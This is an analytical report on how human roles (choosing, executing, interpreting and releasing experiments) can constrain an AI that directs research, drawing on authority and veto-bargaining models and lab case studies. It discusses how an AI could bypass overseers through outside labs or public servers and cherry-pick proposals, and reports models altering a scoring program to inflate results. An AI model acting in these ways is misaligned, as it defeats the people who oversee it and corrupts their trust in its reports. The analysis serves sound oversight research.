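# Which human role constrains an AI that directs research

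## The four human roles and the difference between a real and a nominal one

An AI research director is an AI system that decides what a research programme does next, whether people or machines carry out the work. The idea is older than the language models that have made it practical. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces it to Adam, a robot scientist that King's group built to study yeast genes. Adam held rival hypotheses, picked experiments that would distinguish between them, ran them with laboratory robotics, interpreted the data, revised the probability of each hypothesis, and then repeated the cycle. This cycle is called the research loop. A successor called Eve ran a similar loop on drug candidates, and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5 has since directed laboratory work.

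King grades such systems from 0 to 5 by how far people intervene. At level 3 the machine selects and runs experiments, but people have fixed the question and the range of experiments. At level 4 it formulates its own subsidiary questions, designs and runs the experiments and communicates the conclusions, while people specify "high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points". That is close to an AI research director in the full sense. People do most of this specifying before the research starts. The exception is the review points, which can be anything from a veto to a formality.

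When an AI directs research, people may still choose the experiments, carry them out, judge the results or decide what to release. Any of these roles is nominal if the person holding it can only sign off on what the AI is doing, not change or stop it.

### Four roles

Choosing is deciding which questions and experiments the programme pursues. Executing is carrying out an experiment, at a bench or on a computer. Interpreting is judging what a result shows and whether it supports a claim. The release decision is whether to publish a result or put it to use. It differs from interpreting because a person can judge a result sound, such as a method for making a virus more transmissible, and still hold it back.

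Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, use a similar division for systems that run experiments on physical equipment. They ask who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who carries it out and recovers from faults, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. This report counts the first two as choosing, and their scheme doesn't cover release. They also warn against treating these jobs as successive levels of automation. A program can pick each trial from the results so far while a person mixes every sample, or a person can make all the choices and have a scripted robot do the mixing.

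Other papers divide research into stages. *A Survey of Human-AI Collaboration for Scientific Discovery* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses three, and *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable* (Al-Hashimi and Jennings, 2026) uses six. But a person can be present at a stage without deciding anything there. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) lists separately the activity, the actor who performs it, and the authority to turn the outcome into a decision that matters. For example, a critic, human or artificial, may find a fatal flaw but have no authority to stop the work.

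Their examples show that "choosing" can mean different things. The Virtual Lab is a team of AI agents that designed antibody fragments against the virus that causes Covid-19. A human researcher sets its objective and can redirect the inquiry with high-level feedback, while an AI "principal investigator" runs the discussions. In Co-Scientist, AI agents generate and rank hypotheses, and a human scientist selects which ones go on to experimental validation. She is choosing from an option list, the set of experiments or plans that somebody else has put before her.

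Some research has no human executor. In machine learning the experiment is a program, and in mathematics much of the work can also be written as one. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to working with AI in those two fields, describes an agent that runs one experiment after another for hours or days without waiting for anyone, while the researcher sets the direction and reviews periodically. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) bases its scale of autonomy on whether the work can proceed without people. It counts a feedback loop as closed only if the agent completes it and the loop has no mandatory human gates, which are points where work cannot continue until a person approves. A chemistry agent that finishes its calculations alone but then needs permission to use the laboratory has closed the computational loop but not the physical one. People who no longer execute the research can still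 have other roles in it. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has a level for "human-verified, AI-executed" research, in which the machine does substantial parts of the work and people keep the authority to verify and accept it.

One person can hold several roles. A doctoral student with a small project may choose, execute and interpret in the same afternoon.

### An institute with 200 proposals a week

In a hypothetical institute, an AI drafts 200 experiment proposals a week. Technicians do the bench work, and the laboratory can run ten experiments a week. One scientist chooses which ten, and she can examine ten files in depth a week. A board decides on release.

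A file may be a proposal or the write-up of a finished experiment, so if the scientist also interprets results, she has to split the ten files she can read between the two jobs. Even if she spends all ten on proposals, the other 190 get a glance at most. Everybody still outranks the AI on the organisation chart. The scientist can reject any proposal, the technicians can refuse to run it, and the board can withhold the result. The numbers are invented, but what matters is that there are far more proposals than the laboratory can run and very little time to read them.

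### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate that board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. A superior can always overrule her subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, which gives him real authority.

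Their model has one superior, one subordinate and several possible projects that look alike until someone investigates them. At most one goes ahead. Each party would suffer badly from at least one project, so nobody picks at random. The superior learns what all the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Each can raise that probability by putting in more time and effort. If the superior knows, she takes the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If she doesn't know and he does, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it. If neither knows, no project goes ahead. The subordinate therefore decides, in effect, with probability (1 − E)e.

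Put the scientist in the superior's chair and the AI in the subordinate's, with E = 0.1 and e = 0.9. The scientist decides in 10% of cases. The AI decides in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and in the remaining 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, nobody does anything. Her formal authority is complete in every one of these cases. To decide as often as the AI does, she would have to know what is at stake about 47% of the time, nearly five times as often as she does now. (The fit with the institute is rough. In the model a person learns about every project or about none, whereas the scientist knows ten files well and the other 190 hardly at all.)

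Losing real authority need not hurt the superior. The model's congruence parameter, α, is the share of her best possible gain, B, that she still gets when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, her expected gain is EB + (1 − E)eαB. With the figures above, this is 0.83B if α is 0.9 and 0.18B if α is 0.1, although the AI has control 81% of the time in both cases.

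The same parameter, α, also determines how hard the superior looks. A small increase in her chance of knowing is worth (1 − αe)B per unit of probability, which is 0.19B when α is 0.9 and 0.91B when α is 0.1. She therefore has very little reason to check a capable subordinate whose interests match hers. In practice she has to rely on her own estimate of α, so she will inspect an AI whose aims only seem to match hers as lightly as one whose aims actually do.

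Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model with the AI on the superior's side. As the AI gets better, the human subordinate puts in less effort and may "fall asleep at the wheel". They also point out that an AI has no significant effort costs beyond the fixed cost of developing it. In the original model, firms that give up control gain initiative, because a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him stops looking for good projects. A research AI, though, presumably drafts its 200 proposals whether or not it expects to be overruled. If so, closer checking takes staff time and causes delay but doesn't reduce initiative.

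### When blind approval stops making sense

The 81% figure assumes that an uninformed superior would rather approve than refuse. Aghion and Tirole ensure this by making α positive, so that the subordinate's preferred project leaves the superior no worse off than doing nothing, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the result depends on payoffs of this kind. It is then rational for her to approve a recommendation blind, even though picking a project blind would be foolish.

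The assumption is probably fair for most AI systems now in use. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) grants that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though it notes that alignment problems can still show up in undesirable ways. But an AI research director's interests may diverge too far from those of the person approving its proposals for blind approval to be sensible, and she may be unable to tell whether they do. Suppose that she gains 0.8B by approving an ordinary proposal blind and loses 20B by approving one from a director with badly divergent aims. Blind approval stops being worthwhile once she puts the chance of the bad case at just under 4%, even though she would still believe that her AI is very probably fine.

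The footnote also contains a partial remedy, which gives the superior some use of her authority. If she knows only that one project would harm her, she can refuse every proposal until the subordinate shows that his isn't that project. This works with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the other party can verify instantly and at no cost. With soft information, she has only the subordinate's suggestion. A forecast of what an unrun experiment will show is mostly soft, so the remedy looks weaker for research than for, say, a set of accounts.

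The smaller assumption that a subordinate will admit when he knows nothing, because a blind pick could hurt him, may also fail. The 9% of cases in which nothing happens depend on it. King notes that language-model systems can generate plausible hypotheses without experimental support. If an uninformed AI submits proposals anyway, and the scientist can't tell that they are uninformed, some of that 9% will become approvals based on no one's knowledge.

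### Four tests of leverage

From here on, leverage means the ability of a person in a role to change or stop what the AI research director brings about. A role is nominal if it exists on paper but its holder does not change the outcome in practice. Zheng and colleagues make much the same distinction for human approval. For them, an approval has substance only if the approver can examine the evidence and critics' objections to the proposal, ask for more tests, and actually overrule the AI or escalate the decision. Without those powers, her approval may be "ceremonial", and she may still be blamed for results she could not control. The model of authority helps sort requirements like these into four tests.

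A role is real only if its holder can change the outcome. In the model this is always true, because a superior who knows and disagrees gets her way. In the institute, somebody has to check that it is true. The scientist has changed nothing if she strikes out a proposal and the same experiment comes back the next week under another title, or if her objection goes into a comment field that the laboratory never opens.

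The scientist must have information that the AI did not select. E is the chance that the superior finds out for herself what the projects are worth, so the arithmetic above means little if all her knowledge comes from the subordinate. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies Aghion and Tirole to commercial AI systems and argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. In the institute, the scientist needs a source besides the files that the AI wrote, such as raw data, a colleague who knows the field, or a measurement she ordered herself. She also needs the competence and time to use it, because raw data that she can't analyse before the decision is due adds nothing to E.

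The superior must be able to refuse a bad proposal without ending up worse off than if she had approved it. In the model, doing nothing after a refusal is worth zero, which is optimistic. If refusing leaves ten laboratory slots idle and puts a grant at risk, and that outcome is worth −0.5B, an uninformed superior will approve even a proposal that she expects to lose her 0.4B. Aghion and Tirole also consider a case where the superior can intervene only after a project has started, at a fixed cost. She then overrules her subordinate only when she has more at stake than the intervention costs.

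Finally, the AI must not be able to bypass her. The model leaves this condition out because it includes only one superior and no other route for the AI to take. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause civilisational harm, raises the possibility that a system could have technical access beyond its authorisation or influence a person who holds the decision rights. For example, an AI that can place orders with an outside contract laboratory could run experiments without the institute's technicians, and one that can post files to a public server could publish without the board.

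A role can fail one of these tests and still be useful. A scientist who sees only what the AI shows her may catch a wrong control or a statistical error, because an AI that has made an honest mistake has no reason to hide the evidence from her, though an AI with aims of its own might. Most experiments on human checks in AI-run research measure the quality of the work, so a good score is weak evidence that the same person could restrain an AI director whose aims differed from hers.

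Leverage is also hard to infer from a record of decisions. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but note that the count needs correcting, because a subordinate who knows his favourite project will be rejected doesn't propose it. If the scientist has approved all ten proposals every week for a year, her role may be nominal, or the AI may have stopped sending her proposals she would refuse. They also suggest checking afterwards whom the decisions benefit. That can work for project engineers, whose managers know their tastes, but for an AI research director somebody would first have to find out its aims.

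## The view that choosing the experiments is what counts

Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory-AI venture LabOS, compares AI in the laboratory to driverless cars. He told GEN, a biotechnology trade magazine, that driverless cars crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same environment, so people should set the destinations but needn't always drive. Cong would have AI carry out the experiments while scientists set the objectives and constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results. He would also instruct the AI to always get human approval for any action that isn't in the protocol.

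The comparison works best when the destination, here the research goal, is as specific as a street address. "Find a licensed drug that stops scarring in liver tissue" comes close, but an AI research director told to "understand ageing" would have to decide most of the goal for itself.

### Scarce laboratory time

Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, argues from scarcity. AI makes hypotheses cheap, but it doesn't make a biology experiment or a season of climate fieldwork cheap. Somebody therefore has to decide which few hypotheses to test, and that depends on what people think matters. Tan grants that an AI might become good at some of these decisions, but nobody could hold it accountable for them. Selecting and evaluating therefore become the scientist's defining roles, and selecting lasts as long as the research does, because somebody must keep deciding which directions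 to drop. (Tan's group also runs a website, Hypogenic.ai, where scientists rate research ideas.)

Google DeepMind, which builds idea generators, describes the same bottleneck in *Conjecture Machines* (2026). Many scientists already struggle to get time in experimental facilities, and automation can't make cells grow faster. Research that runs entirely on computers has the problem too. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) starts from the observation that AI agents propose experiments faster than they can run them.

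When slots for experiments are scarce, whoever assigns them seems to have leverage over the AI. At the institute with 200 proposals and ten slots a week, the scientist turns down 95% of the AI's proposals. She also decides before the experiments are run, so any she rejects can't produce a dangerous organism or a misleading result, whereas the people who interpret and release results have to deal with whatever already exists.

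Machines may also choose badly. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that automated selection may favour problems that are cheap, easy to measure or likely to give a positive result over slow and uncertain work. In the system it describes, people decide research agendas, major spending and whether to stop a project. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly criticises how current systems select problems, citing the McNamara fallacy of attending to what one can measure and ignoring the rest.

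### Four acts of choosing

Choosing experiments involves four acts: setting the goal, writing the list of options, picking from a list someone else wrote, and vetoing a single item. These arguments mostly treat the four as one job, although each gives a person a very different amount of influence.

Setting the goal affects every later step, but only loosely, since hundreds of different experiments would serve the goal of stopping liver scarring. Writing the list of options constrains the AI more tightly, because an experiment that isn't on the list doesn't normally happen. It is also the most work, so an institute will be tempted to give it up as soon as an AI can draft 200 proposals a week. Picking from the list requires some knowledge of everything on it, whereas a veto requires knowledge of only one item. The veto is therefore the least work of the four, and probably the role people are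 most likely to keep when they are busy.

### A proposer facing a yes-or-no vote

A model from political economy shows how little power a veto can give. In Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), officials propose a level of public spending, which voters accept or refuse. If they refuse, spending goes to a fallback level fixed in advance.

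When the model is applied to research, every possible plan is a point on a line, ordered by ambition. The fallback, carrying on as before, is at 0. The chooser's ideal plan is at 3 and the proposer's is at 8, and each prefers plans closer to their own ideal. The proposer makes one offer.

The fallback is 3 steps from the chooser's ideal, so she will accept anything from 0 to 6, which is no further away than that. The proposer offers 6, and she accepts (or, if a tie isn't enough for her, she accepts 5.99). She ends up as far from her ideal as if nobody had proposed anything, so the proposer gets all the gain from agreement.

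If the fallback worsens to −2, perhaps because a refusal would lose the laboratory a grant, it is 5 steps from her ideal. She will then accept anything up to 8, so the proposer gets exactly what it wanted. In general, if her ideal is c and the fallback is q, with q below c, the most she will accept is 2c − q. Each step by which the fallback worsens lets the proposer move the outcome one step closer to its own ideal, until it gets there.

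| Fallback | Plans she will accept | What the proposer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 to 6 | 6 |
| −2 | −2 to 8 | 8 |

In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) emphasized this dependence on the fallback, which they called the reversion point.

The chooser in this model knows exactly what every plan is worth to her. She still gets 6 instead of 3 because, unlike Aghion and Tirole's informed superior, she can only say yes or no.

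Her veto still has some value. With the fallback at 0, it moves the outcome from 8 down to 6, and she never ends up with something worse than the fallback. If the worry is that an AI research director might propose something catastrophic, a veto may be most of what she needs, provided she recognises the catastrophe. It is much less useful for getting the research she wants. When the fallback is −2, the veto changes nothing, so her role is nominal by the test of whether she can refuse without ending up worse off.

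### Ten proposals out of 200

Whether a scientist who picks ten proposals from 200 is much better placed than a voter with one offer depends on how the 200 are spread out. If they all lie between 6 and 8, she takes the ten nearest to 6 and is hardly better off than with a single offer. She would do better with a list of five that included one at 3.

An AI can propose a narrow range of experiments even if it isn't scheming. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* identifies a loss of diversity that comes from training models on people's preferences, so 200 proposals from one model may be variations on a few themes.

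Her fallback matters as much as the list. If leaving ten slots idle would be a scandal, she is near the bottom row of the table and will approve nearly anything. But if she has a stock of experiments ready to run, designed by her or her colleagues, and they sit at 2 on the line, she can reject anything beyond 4. Even if she never runs them, they let her insist on better proposals. Keeping such a stock seems to be the easiest way to strengthen a person who has lost control of the option list, although somebody has to spend time designing experiments that may never be run.

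The scientist also benefits from being hard to predict. Romer and Rosenthal's proposer knows the limit of what the other side will accept and makes an offer right at that limit. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer who doesn't know what the other side wants, and finds that when a veto looks likely enough, the proposer does best to offer a wide menu and let the other side choose. An AI with a year of the scientist's approvals on file probably has a good idea of what she will accept, and so has less reason to offer her a wide menu.

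So far the approver has understood everything she is offered, but the scientist at the institute can read only ten files in depth. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) study approvers who may be unable to judge what they are shown. In their main example, each available plan is worth some amount x to the proposer and 2 − x to the approver, and x averages 1, so a plan drawn at random benefits both on average. But a proposer who knows that the approver can't read the plans will send the one with the highest x. With three plans to choose from, the highest x averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83, so the approver still expects to gain and should accept. With four it averages 2.08, so she expects to lose and should refuse, even though about 86% of the individual plans would benefit both.

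Requiring a list of two raises the limit from three plans to six, since a blind pick now gets her the average of the proposer's two favourites. For very large pools Ali and colleagues found that, in this example, the list must contain about 37% of everything the proposer had available before a blind pick is worth making. So the figure of 200 means little until somebody asks how many candidates the AI discarded. If it started with 10,000, it has shown the scientist 2% of them, and 37% would be 3,700 files. (The fit is loose again, because their approver understands either every item on the list or none.)

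A list does help an approver who can understand the items on it. When she had a one-in-four chance of understanding what she saw, she did better with two options than with one at every pool size Ali and colleagues plotted, because she could choose the good option and reject the bad one.

They also tested random selection. With eight plans and the same one-in-four chance, a random draw from the whole pool was worth 1.03 to the approver, compared with 0.10 when the proposer selected. The proposer also gained, from 0.58 to 0.90, because she no longer had a reason to refuse. An institute could copy this by giving two or three slots a week to proposals drawn at random from everything the AI generated, including discards. It would need a complete log of the discards, and a biased pool would still produce a biased draw.

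Greater productivity doesn't fix the problem. In one of Ali and colleagues' cases, a proposer who found plans twice as fast held out for plans that suited him better, the approver trusted him less, and both ended up worse off. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) shows that a proposer who also designs the evidence can gain still more.

### The liver fibrosis comparison

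These models assume that the proposer's interests differ from the chooser's. If their interests are the same, the chooser might do best to let the AI choose, and one much-repeated result suggests this. Gary Peltz of Stanford was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue after chronic injury. According to Google DeepMind, Peltz picked two candidates based on his reading and decades of expertise, and Co-Scientist picked three. Two of Co-Scientist's picks helped in human liver cells, while neither of Peltz's did.

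The original paper, which Peltz co-wrote, gives a more complicated account. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist for testable hypotheses about epigenomic changes, which alter how cells use their genes without altering the DNA sequence. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three biological targets, HDAC, BRD4 and DNMT1. Peltz chose SMARCA2/4 and EZH2, the latter because drugs against it had reduced fibrosis in two mouse models. The team tested three drugs against BRD4 and one against each of the other targets. Neither drug for Peltz's targets reduced scarring. All three BRD4 drugs blocked it, and so did the HDAC drug, a licensed cancer medicine called vorinostat. The DNMT1 drug failed and was toxic to the cells.

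The tests used organoids, tiny three-dimensional cultures of several kinds of liver cell, grown from one line of human stem cells. Across the whole study, the team imaged 16,333 organoids and tested 25 drugs. For vorinostat and the BRD4 drugs, they measured scarring in at least three batches, with more than 30 organoids per treatment. This is decent evidence that these drugs have some effect in these organoids. But the organoids contain no immune cells. The team also added the drugs at the same time as the chemical that triggers scarring, so the experiment tested whether the drugs prevent scarring, not whether they repair a scarred liver.

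The comparison between the AI's choices and Peltz's rests on five targets. If two of the five were always going to work, and three had been assigned to the AI and two to Peltz at random, the AI would have had a 30% chance (3/5 × 2/4) of getting both that worked. Also, twelve of the paper's 21 authors worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which makes Co-Scientist.

People picked from both the AI's list of options and Peltz's, so this wasn't quite a comparison between a human choice and a machine's choice, either. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026), experts selected the three hypotheses from among the system's top-ranked ones. People had also set the goal and confined the search to epigenomic targets.

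Even so, results like this put pressure on people to stop overriding the AI. Scarce laboratory time was the reason for keeping the choice in human hands, but once the AI has the better record, scarcity becomes a reason to hand the choice over. Suppose that 40% of the AI's proposals succeed and 20% of the scientist's own do. Each slot she takes for herself then means 0.2 fewer successes on average, so taking three slots a week means about 30 fewer a year. She can hardly ever show that an override was right, because her failures are recorded but nobody runs the proposals she displaced. Guan and colleagues could compare the two sets of picks only because they ran both.

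However, a director with its own aims could have just as good a record. It could find plenty of drugs that work while steering the programme towards the questions it prefers.

### When attractive ideas meet the experiment

A larger study gives people some reason to keep overriding the AI. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took ideas for research on language models that expert reviewers had already scored. Human experts had written some of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others. The team randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out. Fifty-eight reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, then scored the resulting papers.

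| Mean score out of 10 | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out | Expert ideas on paper | Expert ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the expert ideas on all four measures before anyone tried the ideas, and lower on all four afterwards. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the expert ideas' scores on every measure. The expert ideas' final lead is less certain, because the difference wasn't statistically significant when each of the 19 expert ideas and 24 AI ideas counted once.

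Part of the explanation is that a reviewer reading a proposal has to assume the method will work. One reviewer wrote that an idea would be worth publishing if the experiments showed a real improvement, but that is true of many ideas. The AI proposals also included steps that the researchers couldn't carry out. One required a dataset that doesn't exist. Six included studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. The gap remained, though, when Si and colleagues left those six out.

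This is a good argument against approving a proposal because it reads well, but it also counts against human pickers. The correlation between an idea's overall score as a proposal and its score after the work was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the expert ones. Both are close to zero, and the samples are small. If expert reviewers can't tell from a proposal how the project will turn out, the scientist who reads ten files in depth may be picking more or less at random, at least on quality. (Trials that add or remove human checks early in a project test this more directly.) She could still be good at noticing dangerous or irrelevant experiments, which the scores didn't measure.

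### What newer models have changed

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, and its agent got no feedback on how its ideas performed. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave newer models that feedback. Their system turns each idea into code, runs it and returns a score. The model then proposes another batch, which includes both new ideas and variations on those that beat the baseline. One task was to train a small model to do mathematics. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.4% in ten rounds or fewer, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford graduate class. The other task was to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The time fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution takes 2.1 minutes.

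AI ideas can now hold up when they are carried out, at least where a single number measures success. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving with more rounds, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early. These models are about a year old, so the remaining gap may well have narrowed. When the team instead trained a model by rewarding it for good experimental results, the model settled on a few ideas that were easy to implement, so its options were again bunched together.

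People didn't choose the experiments in this system, but they did set the goal, which was a score. Several times during development, the models altered the program so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict, which improves the score without improving the training. The researchers had to rewrite the test and lock the settings used for scoring. Setting a score as the goal constrains an AI only as long as the AI can't reach that score without doing the intended work.

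AI is also starting to take over the task of picking from a list. In mid-2025, Wen, Si and colleagues found in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* that leading off-the-shelf models did no better than chance at guessing which of two research ideas would work better. Their purpose-built system reached 63.6% on a test of whether its skill generalised. *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, from October 2026, draws on more than 2,600 records of real machine-learning experiments. In that study, giving a model the lessons from three other research settings cut its selection regret in a new one by 78%. Selection regret is the shortfall between the option the model picked and the best one available. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes an agent that divides a fixed budget among research directions and matches or beats a rival system with fewer attempts.

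All of this is research on AI, where experiments are programs and records are plentiful, so a scientist choosing among liver drugs may keep her advantage longer. Tan would answer that an AI still can't be accountable for the choice, however good its forecasts. That is true, but a scientist who approves the AI's ranking because she can't improve on it is accountable for a decision she didn't really make. She has more influence over what the ranking is for, because a forecast of which drug will reduce scarring doesn't settle whether the institute should be working on scarring at all.

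## The view that carrying out the experiments is what counts

An AI that has set the goal, listed the options and picked the ten best has still produced only text. In a laboratory science, nothing comes of that text until somebody orders the reagents, thaws the cells and loads the instruments. The AI may persuade the scientist who chooses to approve everything, but her technicians can still refuse, work slowly or tell an outsider what the institute is making. On this view, that gives them more leverage than anyone who only handles the paperwork.

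Le Cong, who compared laboratory AI to driverless cars, relies on this argument when discussing danger. GEN paraphrases Cong as saying that a rogue AI "still needs a human accomplice" to manufacture and release a virus. Cong also expects manufacturing standards, inspections and quality control to add further human checks. Yet Cong considers carrying out experiments less important than setting goals, and would hand most of the bench work to AI. That would remove the people the safety argument depends on from the laboratory, although factories might still have human workers.

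The executor's position also rests on skill. Google DeepMind notes that models have the knowledge in papers and textbooks but lack the craft that lets a scientist get a cell line to grow. An AI director therefore needs the executor's help as well as her consent. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, says in Michigan Public's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026) that biology has been hard to control, which has offered some protection against misuse, and that AI may now let people with little or no training run experiments with questionable goals. If Endy is right, executors have had a veto partly because so few people could do their work.

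### Two projects directed by GPT-5

Two OpenAI projects make a useful comparison because the same model designed the experiments in both. People did the bench work in the first, and robots did most of it in the second.

| | With Red Queen Bio | With Ginkgo Bioworks |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | People | People |
| Choosing the experiments | GPT-5, 8 to 10 reactions at a time | GPT-5, 78 recipes to a plate |
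| Executing | Scientists, by hand | Robots, with people preparing and loading materials |
| Interpreting | GPT-5 between rounds; people retested the best results | GPT-5 between rounds; people retested the best recipes |
| Release decision | The companies | The companies |
| Rounds | Five, plus one on a separate step | Six, over six months |
| Limits set beforehand | Harmless system, fixed prompts, no cell extracts | Fixed plate layout, listed reagents and volumes, a software check on every design |
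| Changes people made | Postponed reactions that needed custom reagents | Changed the stocks, DNA, cell extract, reagent list and GPT-5's tools |
| Refusals reported | None | None |

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes the project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 had to improve a cloning protocol, a routine procedure in which scientists join a gene to a ring of DNA and get bacteria to copy it. In each round, GPT-5 proposed a batch of reactions, scientists ran them and counted the bacterial colonies, and the best results went into the next prompt. After 44 reactions over five rounds, plus 13 variations on the step that gets the DNA into the bacteria, the protocol produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from a simple change to that step. Spinning the cells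 down, removing half the liquid and resuspending them gave a 36-fold improvement by itself. GPT-5's more inventive idea, adding two helper proteins to the joining reaction, gave a 2.6-fold improvement.

According to OpenAI, people only carried out the protocols and uploaded the data. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* describes the same division of labour. The companies chose this arrangement because they wanted to measure what GPT-5 could do without human guidance. The scientists had in effect agreed not to steer the research, and nobody asked them to make anything alarming, so the lack of refusals is no evidence of what they would do if asked.

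The people who carried out the experiments still had influence over the result. The first screen measured each reaction only once, and OpenAI suspects that one successful family of reactions was very sensitive to the condition of the cells and to how people handled the DNA afterwards. When the team retested the top eight reactions, many of the effects shrank. Small differences in handling could therefore have advanced or set back an idea for several rounds, and GPT-5 had no information about the lab work except what people uploaded. But an executor can't openly use this influence to constrain the AI, because spoiling a run on purpose is falsifying data, and someone who spoils one by accident isn't constraining anyone.

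### Executors who supply the materials

The second project moved the work to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. GPT-5 designed recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the machinery from broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 reactions on 580 plates and a 40% fall in the cost of the test protein, from the previous record of $698 a gram to $422.

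The technical paper shows how much people did in a laboratory that both companies call autonomous. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, list who did what, and by that list 27 of the 52 authors made, prepared or loaded physical materials. Two ran GPT-5's design work. (All 52 are current or former employees of the two companies, which funded the project, and Ginkgo sells the equipment.)

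In the first round, repeat measurements of the same recipe varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff diluted some stock solutions and changed others that were forming solids, and the typical variation fell to 17%. GPT-5 then suggested so many new ingredients in its notebook entries that the team asked it to rank them. Staff bought the ones they could find but left out most of the enzymes because nobody sold them. After the third round, they switched to a different DNA design and improved the cell extract. For the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, data-analysis software and a preprint by the rival laboratory whose record they wanted to beat.

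Performance jumped in that fourth round, but nobody can say how much was due to GPT-5, because the team made all these changes at about the same time. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that Michael Jewett, who led the rival laboratory, called the resulting recipe "broadly similar" to his own.

The staff thus did much to shape the programme without refusing anything. An AI director can choose only experiments whose ingredients are in stock, so whoever controls the stockroom controls the director's options. This control may be the executors' best source of leverage, since it limits every experiment at once and doesn't require anyone to understand each recipe. At Ginkgo, though, people used it only to help GPT-5 reach the goal the companies had set, so the project doesn't show whether the same staff would have withheld an ingredient as a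 restraint.

Most rejections of GPT-5's designs came from software, which automatically checked their layout, ingredients and volumes. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the team needed because some failed this check. Two seriously flawed plates out of 480 still got through. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, and every well contained only glucose and ribose. The robots ran the plate, and it made no protein. A person mixing it by hand would probably have noticed that she was dispensing only sugar.

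Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes the other flawed plate, or one very like it. GPT-5 had tried to fit in so many new ingredients that it specified a negative amount of water. According to the magazine, technicians saw the problem and ran the experiments anyway at a slightly larger volume. Smith and colleagues, however, write that they discovered both flawed plates after running them and then tightened the software check. If the magazine is right, the technicians noticed an impossible instruction and found a way to comply, which is a sensible response to an honest mistake on a harmless task, but a habit that an AI with worse aims could benefit from.

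### Robin and its human hands

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin, a system that leaves all the bench work to people and automates much of the rest. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025, *Robin*) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed ten disease mechanisms and chose one, in which retinal cells lose their ability to clear away debris. It then proposed and ranked 30 existing drugs that might restore that ability. People tested the top five, uploaded the measurements and told Robin what kind of analysis to do. Robin proposed a follow-up experiment and a second set of drugs, and people tested ten of those drugs. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug.

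Robin had suggested measuring how well the cells consumed fragments of light-sensing cells, the debris they deal with in the eye, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they had some. This choice changed what the experiment measured, and the researchers could make it because Robin writes experimental outlines, not step-by-step protocols. The preprint credits Robin with all the "experimental plans" in its main text. The abstract of the later version in *Nature*, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), has "experimental directions" instead, which seems closer to what happened.

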